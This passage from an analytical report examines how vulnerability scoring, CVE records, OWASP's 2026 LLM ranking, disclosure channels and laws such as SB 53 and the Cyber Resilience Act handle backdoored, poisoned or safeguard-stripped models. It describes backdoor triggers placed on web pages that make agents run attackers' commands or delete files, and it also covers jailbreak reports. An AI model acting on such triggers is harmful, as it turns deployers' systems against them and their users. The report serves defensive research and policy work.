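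| Backdoor in the weights | AV:N/AC:H/PR:N/UI:R/S:U/C:N/I:H/A:N | 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.62 ≈ 1.62 | 6.42 × 0.56 ≈ 3.60 | 5.3 |
| Safeguard removal by a holder | Any, with C:N/I:N/A:N | Any | 0 | 0.0 |

These vectors are illustrative, and another scorer could reasonably choose different ones. The backdoor's complexity is rated high because the trigger has to reach the model while it is running, and the attacker may not control that. If the attacker can put the trigger on a web page that the model will read, a low complexity rating is more accurate, and the score rises to 6.5.

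The damage is harder to settle. If the backdoor produces one false fact of little consequence, a scorer might rate the damage to integrity as low (0.22 instead of 0.56), which gives 3.1. If the model drives an agent and the trigger makes it run an attacker's command, all three kinds of damage could be high, which gives 7.5. The scorer might also treat the customer's computer as a separate component from the model. CVSS then uses a different formula, with J standing for the expression in square brackets above:

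1.08 × [E + 7.52(J − 0.029) − 3.25(J − 0.02)¹⁵] ≈ 1.08 × (1.62 + 6.05) ≈ 8.28

The score rounds up to 8.3. Backdoors that differ only in what they make the model do, and where, can therefore score from 3.1 ("low" in the usual bands) to 8.3 ("high").

FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document* requires scorers to assume the reasonable worst case. For a backdoored open-weight model that some deployers use in agents, this favours the upper end of the range, provided that somebody has shown the backdoor works in agents. OWASP also lets severity depend on the deployment in its 2026 entry on Hidden Context Exposure, which covers leaks of the instructions and other material that an application gives its model. According to Invicti, the severity runs from informational to critical, depending on whether the leak can lead to something worse, such as an attacker running code.

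Scoring unsafe loading above most backdoors is defensible because a loading flaw can give an attacker control of the machine without waiting for a trigger. Upgrading usually removes the flaw, so it makes sense for deployers with limited time to fix the loader first.

The 0.0 for safeguard removal is also correct under CVSS's rules, because the holder's system loses nothing. The score does not mean that the altered model is harmless. The formula has no term for people the holder later harms, so a model that writes ruder jokes would get the same score as one that helps to make a weapon.

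### How far the score can be adjusted

CVSS 3.1 lets people adjust a score for current conditions by multiplying it by three numbers, none above 1. One of these is 0.95 if an official fix exists and 1 if there is no fix. The loading flaw drops from 8.8 to 8.4 when a patch comes out, while the backdoor, which has no fix, stays at 5.3. A team that sorts by adjusted score still sees the loading flaw first, although fixing it takes a routine upgrade and fixing the backdoor might require the supplier to retrain the model.

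The other two numbers depend on evidence. The score is multiplied by 0.91 if nobody has demonstrated a working exploit, and by 0.96 if researchers have good but incomplete evidence of the cause. Together, these would reduce the backdoor's score to 4.7. Discounting poorly supported reports is sensible for most software, because a few days' investigation can often confirm or refute them. But the evidence for a backdoor with an unknown trigger may stay incomplete for as long as people use the model.

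Deployers can also adjust a score to their own needs. A hospital that cares more about correct answers than about secrecy can multiply the integrity figure by 1.5, which raises D to 5.39 and the backdoor's score to 7.1. This is probably the most useful adjustment for altered weights, but each deployer has to make it. It doesn't change the score for safeguard removal, which has an integrity figure of 0.

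CVSS 4.0, which FIRST released in 2023, rates damage to the vulnerable system separately from damage to "subsequent" systems, as Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* explains. A scorer could record that a backdoor corrupts the model's answers and, separately, that it exposes files on a customer's computer, which is clearer than asking whether the damage has crossed a boundary. Version 4.0 also divides user interaction into passive and active, which would distinguish a user whose agent reads a page containing the trigger from one who has to type it.

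Case B would still score 0 if none of these systems suffered damage. A scorer might try to count the computers that the holder later attacks with the model's help as subsequent systems, but those attacks would exploit other flaws. Suppliers can mark a danger to human safety in the supplemental answers, but FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) specifies that these do not change the final score. A team that looks only at the score therefore won't see the warning.

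CVSS has been extended before when it left out something important. Specialists in healthcare and industrial systems had long complained that its scores could mislead in their fields, and version 3.1 introduced a standard way for an industry to add its own questions, as SecurityWeek reported. The intended uses included safety and privacy.

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) takes a similar approach for agents. Its drafts start from a CVSS score and add an assessment of features that can make a flaw more dangerous, such as how freely the agent acts, which tools it can use and whether it remembers earlier sessions.

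For a backdoor in an agent, AIVSS spells out much of what CVSS leaves to the scorer's judgement. Two teams that disagreed about a score could at least see whether they disagreed about the backdoor or about the agent. AIVSS helps less in case B, because a holder who wants dangerous instructions may need only a plain model with no tools or memory, and the people at risk are still outside the system.

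### AI flaws in the CVE list

Scores can rank only the problems that somebody has recorded. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) examined about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025 to estimate how many concern AI. Maugeri's system of AI agents sorted the records into three groups, with one agent proposing a label and another criticising it. The system then matched records in the adversarial group to categories in NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

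About 1.57% of the records, or roughly 2,000, were relevant to AI. Two-thirds of these (1.05% of all records) were traditional flaws in the AI supply chain, here meaning the software used to build and run AI systems. The remaining 0.52%, or about 670 records, involved adversarial attacks on AI itself, and disclosures of these attacks increased from 2024.

The 670 records are not a count of altered models, because NIST's taxonomy also covers prompt injection and other attacks on models with unaltered weights. Maugeri's supply-chain group also differs from OWASP's entry of that name, which includes lookalike models such as the one in case A.

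A classifier can be right more than 99% of the time and still give a poor estimate of a category this rare. If the system had wrongly labelled 0.5% of the other 127,000 or so records as adversarial, it would have produced about 640 false cases, almost as many as it reported in total. It may also have missed adversarial cases, because CVE descriptions are often short. Maugeri recommends giving future systems the full security advisories and related CWE entries, and using more advanced language models.

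He also found that some of NIST's categories were underrepresented, and called for more research and more detailed reports on them. A category may be nearly empty because attackers don't use the method, researchers don't look for it, CNAs decline to record it, or the descriptions are too thin for a classifier to recognise it. These causes have different remedies, and the count alone doesn't show which one applies.

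The threat class assigned to a vulnerability can depend on which model classifies it. Foundjem and colleagues used a small language model to sort CVE records into eight threat classes. One record, CVE-2024-3099, describes a flaw in MLflow, a program for managing models, that lets someone register a model under a name that collides with an existing one. The small model labelled it "model extraction", meaning the theft of a model, with a confidence of 0.52. Because that was below their threshold of 0.60, GPT-4o reviewed the label and changed it to "model-repository poisoning".

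The second label is much better, though GPT-4o's reasoning was partly wrong. It read the flaw's CVSS vector as showing damage only to integrity, when the vector also showed some damage to availability. More importantly for counting, the record describes a flaw in MLflow that could help someone substitute a poisoned model, but it doesn't show that anyone did. A search for "poisoning" in the CVE list can therefore return ordinary software flaws without finding any poisoned models.

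*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) separates flaws in which a language model takes part in the attack, for example because a program acts on the model's output, from other flaws in the surrounding software. Its benchmark contains 41 flaws of the first kind and 75 of the second. The first kind's share, about 35%, is close to the adversarial share of Maugeri's AI-relevant records, but it only weakly supports Maugeri's figure. The definitions differ, and the benchmark isn't a representative sample because the researchers chose flaws they could reproduce by running the software.

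Counts outside CVE can be an even weaker guide to how common attacks are. Of the ten reports that Krawczyk and colleagues found in AVID, which relies on contributors, five date from 2022, three from 2023 and two from 2025. These numbers mostly reflect how many people submitted reports, so the decline doesn't show that AI systems had fewer problems in 2025 than in 2022.

### How OWASP combined votes and incidents

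Until 2026, OWASP ranked the risks in its LLM list by practitioners' judgement alone. For the 2026 edition, it also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Steve Wilson, the list's founder, told ReversingLabs that the project built classifiers to read the records and 6,639 had enough detail to sort. He said this was the first time in three years that the project had enough data to affect its decisions.

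The vote still carried three-quarters of the weight and the incidents one-quarter. The project leaders chose this split because the list is a consensus product, and they thought one noisy year of data should not override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. They expected a quarter to be enough to move an entry when the vote and the incident data differed widely.

The voters' ranking and the incident record differed most on prompt injection and misinformation. Voters ranked prompt injection first, but it would have fallen out of the top ten based on incidents alone. They ranked misinformation near the bottom, but it was near the top in the incident record, and it rose from ninth to seventh.

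The weights don't fully explain the final order. If OWASP had taken a weighted average of positions, prompt injection would have averaged at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, because it was first in the vote and no better than eleventh in the incidents. Invicti reports that the vote and the incidents fully agreed on sensitive information disclosure. If it ranked second in both, it would have averaged about 2 and taken first place. OWASP must therefore have combined something other than positions, such as scores that gave prompt injection a large lead in the vote, or made some allowance for prompt injection's low incident count.

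OWASP's supporters and commentators reported a striking gap for some entries, but not for Data and Model Poisoning. It fell from fourth to fifth, which means little on its own. Excessive Agency, which covers applications that give a model more power than it needs, rose from sixth to third and pushed both Supply Chain and poisoning down a place.

Advait Patel, a security engineer who leads another OWASP project, gave ReversingLabs a similar explanation for Improper Output Handling's much larger fall, from fifth to tenth. He said it dropped because other risks had become more urgent, not because it had become safer. Poisoning may also have fallen in the ranking without the risk itself decreasing.

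An incident count also leaves out how much damage each incident did. Mend.io concluded from the rise of misinformation that the "most expensive failures" are those with no attacker, but a count can't show that. One backdoor in a model that thousands of companies use might cost more than a hundred wrong answers that somebody quickly noticed, yet a database might record it as a single incident.

### Whether the record undercounts altered models

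The incident data on poisoning is also hard to trust because OWASP drew it partly from vulnerability databases, which have no clear place for case A, exclude case B, and admit case C only with evidence that is hard to get. Altered models would therefore be scarce in these databases even if they were common, and the part of the ranking based on incidents would place them too low. Developers might then test for them less and find fewer of them, leaving OWASP even fewer to count in its next edition.

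Part of this argument is sound, but the rise of misinformation is evidence against a strong version of it. Vulnerability databases are poorly suited to recording a model whose output is simply wrong, yet misinformation was near the top of the incident record. OWASP's data must therefore have included many cases that do not look like conventional software flaws, presumably from the database of AI harms. That kind of database can include an altered model whether or not it meets CVE's definition of a vulnerability. The AI Incident Database, for example, has an entry on PoisonGPT.

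A harm database is good at recording effects that people notice, but the cause may be unknown. If a poisoned model gives a patient bad advice, the report will probably describe a wrong answer, and a classifier could reasonably file it under Misinformation. If a backdoored agent deletes files, the natural label is Excessive Agency. Neither incident would then count towards poisoning. About 14% of OWASP's records (1,075) lacked enough detail to sort, and incidents with an undiscovered cause could be unusually common among them.

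The weighting limits the effect of any undercount of incidents. If OWASP scored both the vote and the incidents from 0 to 100, and poisoning got 60 on each, its combined score would be 60. With no recorded incidents, it would be 45. Losing 15 points could move an entry down several places in the middle of a close list, but it couldn't remove a risk that practitioners overwhelmingly considered serious.

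In a passage quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP explained that prompt injection stayed first because teams work hard to stop it, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database and "the public count understates the risk". Invicti reports that the project leaders call this a "defense effect".

A low incident count may reflect good defences, just as a bank with good locks may have few burglaries and still need the locks. But the count alone can't show that the defences are responsible. If a high count is a reason to rank a risk highly and a low count is a sign of good defences, no count could ever lower the ranking. OWASP would need other evidence, such as records of blocked attempts or a comparison between well-defended and poorly defended applications.

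Wilson's own view complicates the explanation, because he told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their prompt-injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. If so, any effect from defences must come mostly from controls around the models, such as limits on what an agent can do. Many successful injections may also never become public, or the people classifying incidents may file them under the damage they cause.

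Undetected attacks on weights and training data are a more likely explanation for a low count of poisoned models than the defence effect. Few deployers have any way to look for an unknown backdoor, and the experiments described earlier showed that poisoned documents and models can pass ordinary checks.

Attacks on training may also be rare. Planting text in a training set is uncertain and means waiting months for a supplier to release a model, while an attacker who can persuade a deployer to open a malicious file may gain control of a machine the same day. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), a position paper on recording AI security incidents, cites earlier work titled "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients". Gradients are calculations central to training, and many laboratory attacks rely on them.

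Data from the security company Expel only slightly supports the rarity explanation. Expel's *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story* examined more than 1,250 AI-related CVE records from 50 vendors and found evidence of exploitation for 4.2% of them. That suggests attackers leave most known flaws in AI products alone. But the figure covers only flaws with CVE records, and an outsider can usually recognise exploitation of a server flaw far more easily than use of a secret trigger.

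A little arithmetic shows why the count can't decide between these explanations. The number of records is roughly

attacks × share that someone detects × share that a database accepts

A single database record could result from 1,000 attacks, if people detected 1% of them and databases accepted a tenth of those detected, or from two attacks, if people detected one and databases accepted it.

Case B shows that the last factor can be close to zero for an attack that is certainly common. Many people who make models without safeguards advertise the fact, so the number of these models doesn't have to be inferred from the catalogue. Case C has no similar check, because an attacker has strong reasons to hide a backdoor.

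Researchers could estimate the detection rate directly by planting backdoors in a set of test models, mixing them with clean ones and counting how many of the backdoors a team finds. Suppose the team finds 40% of the planted backdoors and then finds none in 1,000 popular models chosen at random. If the true share of backdoored models were about 3 / (1,000 × 0.4), or 0.75%, the team would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one, so a much higher share would be unlikely. The result would hold only for backdoors about as easy to find as the planted ones, but it would still be better evidence of how common they are than a low number of CVE records.

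Vendors' own policies are another source of missing records. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that 36% of the 264 vendors it examined offered no channel for disclosing flaws. The lack of a channel would reduce records of ordinary software flaws too, so it doesn't by itself show that altered models are undercounted more than other problems.

### What defenders do with scores and rankings

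Low scores and low counts are a concern only if defenders act on them. The clearest evidence that they do comes from NIST, which runs the NVD. In April 2026 it decided to analyse only priority records, including those for flaws that attackers are known to exploit, and this changed how its staff spend their time.

Under the new rules, if a backdoored model's CVE record isn't a priority, NIST might not add the product details that many scanners rely on. Evidence of exploitation would move the record up the queue, but that evidence is hard to obtain when only a rare trigger activates the backdoor. The CNA could avoid the problem by identifying the model precisely in its own record, with a version and checksum. This effect on models is a reasonable inference from the new rules, but there are hardly any past records with which to measure it.

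The CVE Program is under similar pressure. At its July 2026 conference on AI, participants reported sharply increased workloads, according to the program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026). About 49% of participants worked on receiving and validating reports, and 44% on assigning or publishing CVE records. People with heavy workloads may have been more likely to attend, but records of software flaws found with AI have surged.

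A CNA in that position has good reason to start with the reports it knows how to verify. A short test can often confirm that code is missing a check, but confirming a backdoor might require many runs of a large model and an argument about what its supplier intended. The large number of flaws found by AI could therefore delay work on flaws in AI. Nobody has measured such a delay, and better tools might also free up time for the difficult cases.

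Some research and monitoring starts from what CVE contains. Expel's study followed AI-related CVE records that its security operations centre was already tracking. The benchmark of language-model flaws also uses CVE records, and 20 combinations of AI agent and model were tested on repairing them. Flaws that involved a language model were consistently harder and more expensive to repair than the others. These repairs are changes to programs, so a researcher who wanted to compare ways of removing a backdoor from weights would have to build a different benchmark, without a ready supply of recorded cases.

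There is less evidence about security products. Mend.io's article on the 2026 list advertises a guide to testing AI for prompt injection, jailbreaks and leaks of personal data. Prompt injection and leaks correspond to the top two entries on OWASP's list, and the advertisement doesn't mention poisoning. This could be because tests follow rankings, but it could equally well be because a tester can check for prompt injection in an afternoon and can't do the same for an unknown backdoor. Mend.io also sells inventories of AI components and scans for risky models, so its products cover much more than the three problems in the advertisement.

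OWASP reported more than 10,000 downloads of its list in the first 48 hours. Its announcement also quotes security companies that support the project and sell protection for AI agents. Michael Bargury, co-founder of one of them, Zenity, said that the agreement between votes and incidents on Excessive Agency "tells enterprises where to start". These statements are good evidence that the ranking affects how products are marketed, but they offer little evidence of what customers buy.

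Dave Hayes of FusionAuth told ReversingLabs that a developer working from the list should spend less on hardening a model's inputs and more on limiting what the model can access. The advice suits his company's business and isn't evidence of what developers actually do. Following it would also give deployers some protection from backdoors in agents, even if they budgeted nothing for poisoning, so a lower rank for poisoning need not mean weaker protection from every poisoned model.

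Researchers could use the 2026 edition to measure how the list's rankings affect spending. Improper Output Handling fell five places, while Unbounded Consumption, which includes running up a victim's computing bill, rose four. Researchers could compare companies' tests and budgets for these two risks before and after August 2026, and check whether companies that use the list changed more than similar ones that don't. They would need to allow for other causes, such as computing bills, which would have given companies a reason to control consumption even if OWASP had not changed the ranking.

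## Reporting attacks on weights and training

Incident counts depend on people noticing problems and reporting them. Someone who finds an altered model may have to choose between three kinds of report, which go to different organisations and lead to different records.

### Vulnerabilities, flaws and incidents

A vulnerability report describes a weakness that an attacker could use, whether or not anyone has used it. A flaw report describes model behaviour that goes against the supplier's stated intent, even if no attacker is involved. An incident report describes harm or an intrusion that has already happened.

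*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) defines a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside "the defined intent and scope of the model design". *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines it more broadly, as any conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. This is close to the second half of the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability, with safety added. Under FLARE-AI's definition, nearly every vulnerability is also a flaw, but some flaws, such as a chatbot inventing court cases, are not vulnerabilities.

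*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* has a stricter test for an AI security incident, which must have affected the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system and led to harm, for example to health, critical infrastructure or property. One vulnerability can cause several incidents, and one incident can involve several vulnerabilities, so the taxonomy records them separately and links the records.

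If a researcher finds the backdoor in case C before anyone has used it, there is a vulnerability and a flaw but no incident. An incident occurs if someone sends the trigger to a hospital's agent and the agent deletes patient files. Case B can cause harm without meeting the test, because the harm falls on people rather than an AI system. Some databases record such cases separately, as offensive uses of AI.

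### How coordinated disclosure works

Security researchers normally report a software flaw through coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder tells the supplier privately, the supplier confirms the flaw and prepares a fix, and they publish the details once users can protect themselves. Django took 16 days from report to publication. Many finders allow 90 days, as Google researchers did after they got ChatGPT to reveal some of its training data. If the supplier doesn't respond, the finder can ask a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center for help, or publish anyway.

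The practice took about 30 years to develop. Cattell and colleagues point out that it also protects finders, because following it is evidence of good faith if a supplier threatens legal action. US civilian agencies must have a disclosure policy, and the US Food and Drug Administration requires medical device makers to have a disclosure process.

Altered models are difficult to handle at several points in this process. One difficulty is providing evidence, because people expect a model to make mistakes and a single bad answer proves little. Cattell and colleagues compare reporting such an answer to telling the maker of a spam filter that one unwanted email got through. The maker would learn much more from a repeatable way to get past the filter.

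A backdoor with a known trigger is repeatable, and a finder can present good statistical evidence of it. Suppose the finder gives an agent 20 prompts with the suspected trigger and 20 without it. The agent runs the attacker's command 13 times, always when the trigger is present. If the trigger made no difference, the chance that all 13 would fall among those 20 prompts is

C(20,13) / C(40,13) = 77,520 / 12,033,222,880 ≈ 0.0000064

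where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The figure is less impressive if the finder tried 10,000 phrases before reporting the best one, since luck alone would then produce such a result about 6% of the time. The supplier can deal with that by testing the one reported phrase on fresh prompts. Statistical evidence is therefore a manageable problem once somebody knows the trigger. A finder who has only seen an agent misbehave once, without knowing why, has a much weaker case.

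Working out who else needs to know is harder. The supplier of an open-weight model may not know who has copies, and the owner of each derived model would have to warn its users separately. A closed model has one owner, but outsiders often can't see which version they are using, and they can't reproduce the problem once the supplier replaces that version.

Secrecy is also more awkward for models than for software. During a normal embargo, only the finder and the supplier know how to exploit the flaw. Retraining a model could take months. In the meantime, a deployer could protect itself by blocking the trigger, but only if it knows what the trigger is. Publishing the trigger would help deployers block it and also let attackers use it. A supplier could warn its largest deployers privately first, though it has no private channel to the thousands of people who downloaded the weights.

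*Lazare, veni foras* (2026), which describes how to backdoor agents by reprogramming dormant neurons, recommends confidential analysis and coordinated disclosure before publication when the severity justifies it. It also advises companies to ask vendors which base model they started from and how they modified it. The answers would help a supplier's warning reach the owners of derived models.

### Case C from finder to deployer

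Suppose an engineer at a deployer finds that a certain phrase makes the deployer's agent download and run a stranger's program. The engineer traces the behaviour to an open-weight model that the deployer got from the supplier's own page and did not modify.

The supplier is the natural first contact, if it has a suitable channel. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found that many AI flaw researchers didn't know about existing systems, including those at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI had one form for harmful content and another for vulnerabilities, and a backdoor could plausibly go to either. Google's vulnerability programme accepted only three of the company's four categories of prompt attack. Some suppliers, such as OpenAI, also have policies against assigning CVE numbers to anything they class as model safety.

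The engineer could instead go to the CERT Coordination Center, which accepts reports about any supplier's products and lets reporters stay anonymous. According to Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*, anyone can submit a report on the center's online platform, VINCE, which now refers reports to Gold Eagle, a US government clearinghouse that opened in July 2026. The public can then see reported vulnerabilities and suggested remedies on VINCE. However, McDonald Hopkins' *Gold Eagle Initiative*, a law firm's account from the same summer, describes Gold Eagle as not yet available for public use and its workings as unclear.

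The Gold Eagle clearinghouse, which the Treasury manages, may not give poisoned models much attention. CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* describes its purpose as finding and patching software vulnerabilities with the help of AI tools. Its early work has been on the many flaws those tools find in ordinary code.

The best outcome for the engineer is a CVE number with a record that names the supplier's file, and a lesser one is a note from CERT. In 2019 the security company Skylight Cyber found a way past Cylance's machine-learning malware detector. Cattell and colleagues report that CERT published a vulnerability note about it, but the problem never received a CVE number. The engineer could also submit the backdoor to AVID, which accepts vulnerabilities in any AI system.

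Fewer tools check CERT notes or AVID entries than CVE records, so deployers would be more likely to miss a warning published there. A deployer using a derived model depends on each developer between it and the supplier to pass warnings on. If there are three such developers and each passes on 70% of warnings, the deployer will receive only about a third of them (0.7³ ≈ 0.34).

### Coordinated flaw disclosure and its trial

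Cattell and colleagues propose a parallel process for flaws that don't meet the definition of a vulnerability. The supplier first publishes an extended model card, a document that states the model's intent and scope as precisely as possible. Their example of a measurable intent is that a malware detector wrongly flags at most 0.1% of harmless files. The scope lists known problems that the supplier doesn't expect to solve within a year.

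A finder then submits sample inputs and outputs, with an argument that they violate the card. The supplier checks whether the samples support the claim and whether the problem is within scope. It can reject a report on statistical grounds, for instance because the finder picked only the failures. The finder can appeal to an independent panel, which may examine confidential data that the supplier won't show the finder. An accepted flaw would enter a public list called Common Flaws and Exposures, and the supplier would repeat the test on later versions to see whether the flaw had returned.

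Repeated testing would be especially useful in case C, because a supplier that retrains or fine-tunes a model needs to know whether the trigger still works. The panel would also help a finder whose supplier dismissed a backdoor as normal model error. The main weakness is that suppliers write the cards. Cattell and colleagues mention a sparse card for a model that the French company Mistral intended as a base for others to build on. Few flaws would be reportable against that card. They propose a "common use" clause to bring widespread uses into scope even if the supplier never listed them.

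*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of flaw reporting at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024. Participants tested OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with a filter called WildGuard. Over two days, 495 people prepared 200 reports and earned $7,400 from a prize fund of $10,000. The organisers had deliberately made the model card promise more than OLMo could deliver, so the number of reports is a poor guide to how many flaws a typical card would produce.

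The reports were hard to judge, and McGregor and colleagues compared reviewing each one to a small peer review. They sent most back at the first stage, usually because the participant had shown a single example of a known failure rather than a systematic problem. On the first day they introduced a $50 prize for interesting single examples, alongside $500 for systematic problems. They received so many jailbreaks that by evening they had stopped paying the smaller prize for them. One security engineer, frustrated at first, learned to build broader evidence and won $2,350.

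The panel also learned that it can be hard to tell which component is at fault. When WildGuard detected a harmful prompt, the event's software prompted OLMo again with an instruction to refuse, instead of blocking the answer. This made jailbreaks easier, and participants couldn't see this step. A finder who blamed OLMo's weights would have been partly wrong. The same uncertainty would arise with a suspected backdoor in a product that contains several models and filters.

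The trial showed that people used to reporting software bugs can learn to produce statistical evidence with a lot of in-person help. It didn't test whether the process works for poisoned models, because nobody had altered OLMo for the event.

### Forms, records and identifiers

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems from the reporter's point of view. The number of fields to fill in ranged from seven on OpenAI's vulnerability form to 53 on the form for MITRE's ATLAS. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organisations. Most recorded little about the affected AI system beyond the model's name, although developers told the researchers that they also need the version, how the user accessed it and the user's location.

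Their remedy is FLARE-AI, a single form for reporting vulnerabilities, flaws, hazards and incidents. Six fields are compulsory, and early answers determine which others appear. The reporter can download the finished report or send it in machine-readable form to several developers, coordinators and databases at once. The team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, and some of them tested the form by reporting real flaws they had found earlier. A public demonstration is available, and the researchers say the destinations shown in their diagram have committed to take part. In case C, one submission could reach the supplier, CERT and the site that hosts the weights.

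*Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli, 2024) lists 15 fields that the record of an accepted report should contain, including the model's details, the root cause, affected products, mitigation and current status. Each record would have an "AI-CVE" number and a weakness type from a new list, AI-CWE. One of the four AI-CWE classes covers validation too weak to keep malicious samples out of a system. This class describes the supplier's side of case C better than any existing CWE entry, though it gives a developer little idea of which check to add.

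Their sample record also shows how difficult the fields can be to complete. It describes an attack that determines whether a particular person's data was in a training set. The record lists services from Google and Amazon as the affected products but Facebook as the model's creator, so a security team couldn't tell from it which company had to act. The identifier in the record is only an example, and the proposal has had less practical testing than FLARE-AI or coordinated flaw disclosure.

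The taxonomy in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* has progressed further. Its developers interviewed twelve experts and tried it on single incidents and on larger sets, up to a whole database. They found that different people applying it identified similar topics, but that automatic labelling with a model such as ChatGPT worked less well. In late 2025 ETSI, a European standards body, chose the taxonomy as the basis for a standard on exchanging information about AI incidents.

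A record has to state where in the supply chain the vulnerability began, which is useful for altered models because whoever handles the report can see whom to notify. In case A the origin would be the lookalike's page, and in case C the supplier's training data. The taxonomy's developers also compared nine existing databases in July 2026. AVID had more than 1,500 entries by then, compared with the 50 that Krawczyk and colleagues found on its website. Only four of the nine databases linked to CVE records.

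### The US plan for an AI-ISAC

An Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC) is a body through which companies warn one another about threats, often before the details are public. Most ISACs serve a single industry, such as banking or energy. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for an ISAC for AI, which would share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure.

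Progress on the AI information-sharing centre has been slow. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reported that on 3 February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior official at CISA, described "ongoing policy dialogue" and had no completion date. Cybersecurity Dive added that a draft plan was circulating among agencies, and that Andersen wanted to get the design right so that companies wouldn't feel the need to create a rival group. The centre appears not to have opened since.

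Other bodies have taken over part of the proposed AI-ISAC's purpose. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy* notes that the clearinghouse ordered in June 2026, which became Gold Eagle, resembles the AI-ISAC. In October President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and infrastructure operators (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). CISA, which already handles vulnerability reports from those operators, had no visible part in it. Experts told Geller that the group could stumble without CISA (2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*).

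Companies can voluntarily share AI incidents and vulnerabilities with CISA, using a playbook that CISA (2025) published for its industry partners. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues for using the existing information-sharing centres instead of building another for AI. IT-ISAC is one of those centres and has an interest in the outcome, but a bank that deploys a poisoned model can already report it to the banking sector's centre. A dedicated AI centre would be more useful to model suppliers, because two of them might discover that they had collected the same poisoned pages, which neither could learn from its own data.

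### What the law requires

All these routes are voluntary. The legal duties apply to fewer cases, and most begin only after something has gone wrong.

California's SB 53 applies to frontier models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), counts unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, as a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The developer must report such an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

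Under the injury condition, a thief who copies a frontier model's weights but hasn't yet used them has caused no reportable incident. The law encourages reports about models below the size threshold but doesn't require them. The largest model that Souly and colleagues poisoned took an estimated 2 × 10²² operations to train, roughly a five-thousandth of that threshold.

Reports under SB 53 are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised annual summary of them. The summary may help legislators, but deployers can't use it to find out whether their models are affected.

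In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act requires suppliers of the largest general-purpose models to report "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures" to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Suppliers that sign a voluntary code of practice agree to report details such as the affected models and root causes, and to do so within five days for serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of weights. A signatory may therefore have to report a theft to the AI Office even if SB 53 doesn't cover it.

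The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to software and hardware sold in the EU, regardless of the size of any model they contain. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers that learn of an actively exploited vulnerability in their product have had to send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Both go to a national incident-response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Manufacturers must also inform affected users, which neither SB 53 nor Article 55 requires. They must also report severe security incidents, which could include an intruder changing a supplier's weights.

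The Cyber Resilience Act applies less clearly to a file of weights on its own. A deployer's commercial program that contains a model is plainly a product under the Act. A research group that gives weights away outside any business probably has few duties, and the Act mostly excludes services that run only on a supplier's machines.

### Who owes a report in each case

| | Whom it makes sense to tell | Who may owe a legal report |
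|---|---|---|
| **Case A:** a lookalike with edited weights | The site hosting it, the imitated supplier and any known deployers | A deployer that sells an affected product in the EU, once somebody has exploited the false behaviour |
| **Case B:** a holder removes the safeguards | The supplier, if the method is new, or the police if the holder plans a crime | Nobody for the change itself, but possibly the supplier after very serious harm |
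| **Case C:** a backdoor from poisoned web pages | The supplier, then CERT, and the maintainer of any public dataset that contains the pages | A manufacturer whose EU product somebody has exploited, or the supplier of a very large model after serious harm |

In case A, the imitated supplier normally has no duty to report, because its model and systems are untouched. Whether the deployer has to report depends on what the false answer does. An edit that makes a shopping assistant recommend a fraudulent payment page might count as an exploited vulnerability, but one that only makes a model give a wrong fact about the moon landing hardly would.

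The Cyber Resilience Act's definition of an actively exploited vulnerability excludes most of case B. It requires that a malicious actor has used the vulnerability in a system without the system owner's permission, and here the holder is the owner. SB 53's clause on weights also requires the modification to be unauthorised, which it isn't if the licence allows fine-tuning.

Another part of SB 53 can still require the supplier to report. Critical safety incidents include harm from a "catastrophic risk", such as a frontier model giving expert help with a biological weapon that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The law treats making a model available for others to modify as deploying it. If a holder removed a frontier model's refusals and used it in such an attack, the supplier could therefore have to report the incident even without a break-in. The holder would not, because the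 duty applies to whoever trained the frontier model.

Case C doesn't fit clearly under SB 53. The outsider only published web pages, and the supplier set the weights itself, so it would be hard to call this unauthorised modification. If a stranger used the trigger to make an agent injure someone, the supplier might have to report a "loss of control" of the model, a phrase that the law's list of definitions doesn't explain.

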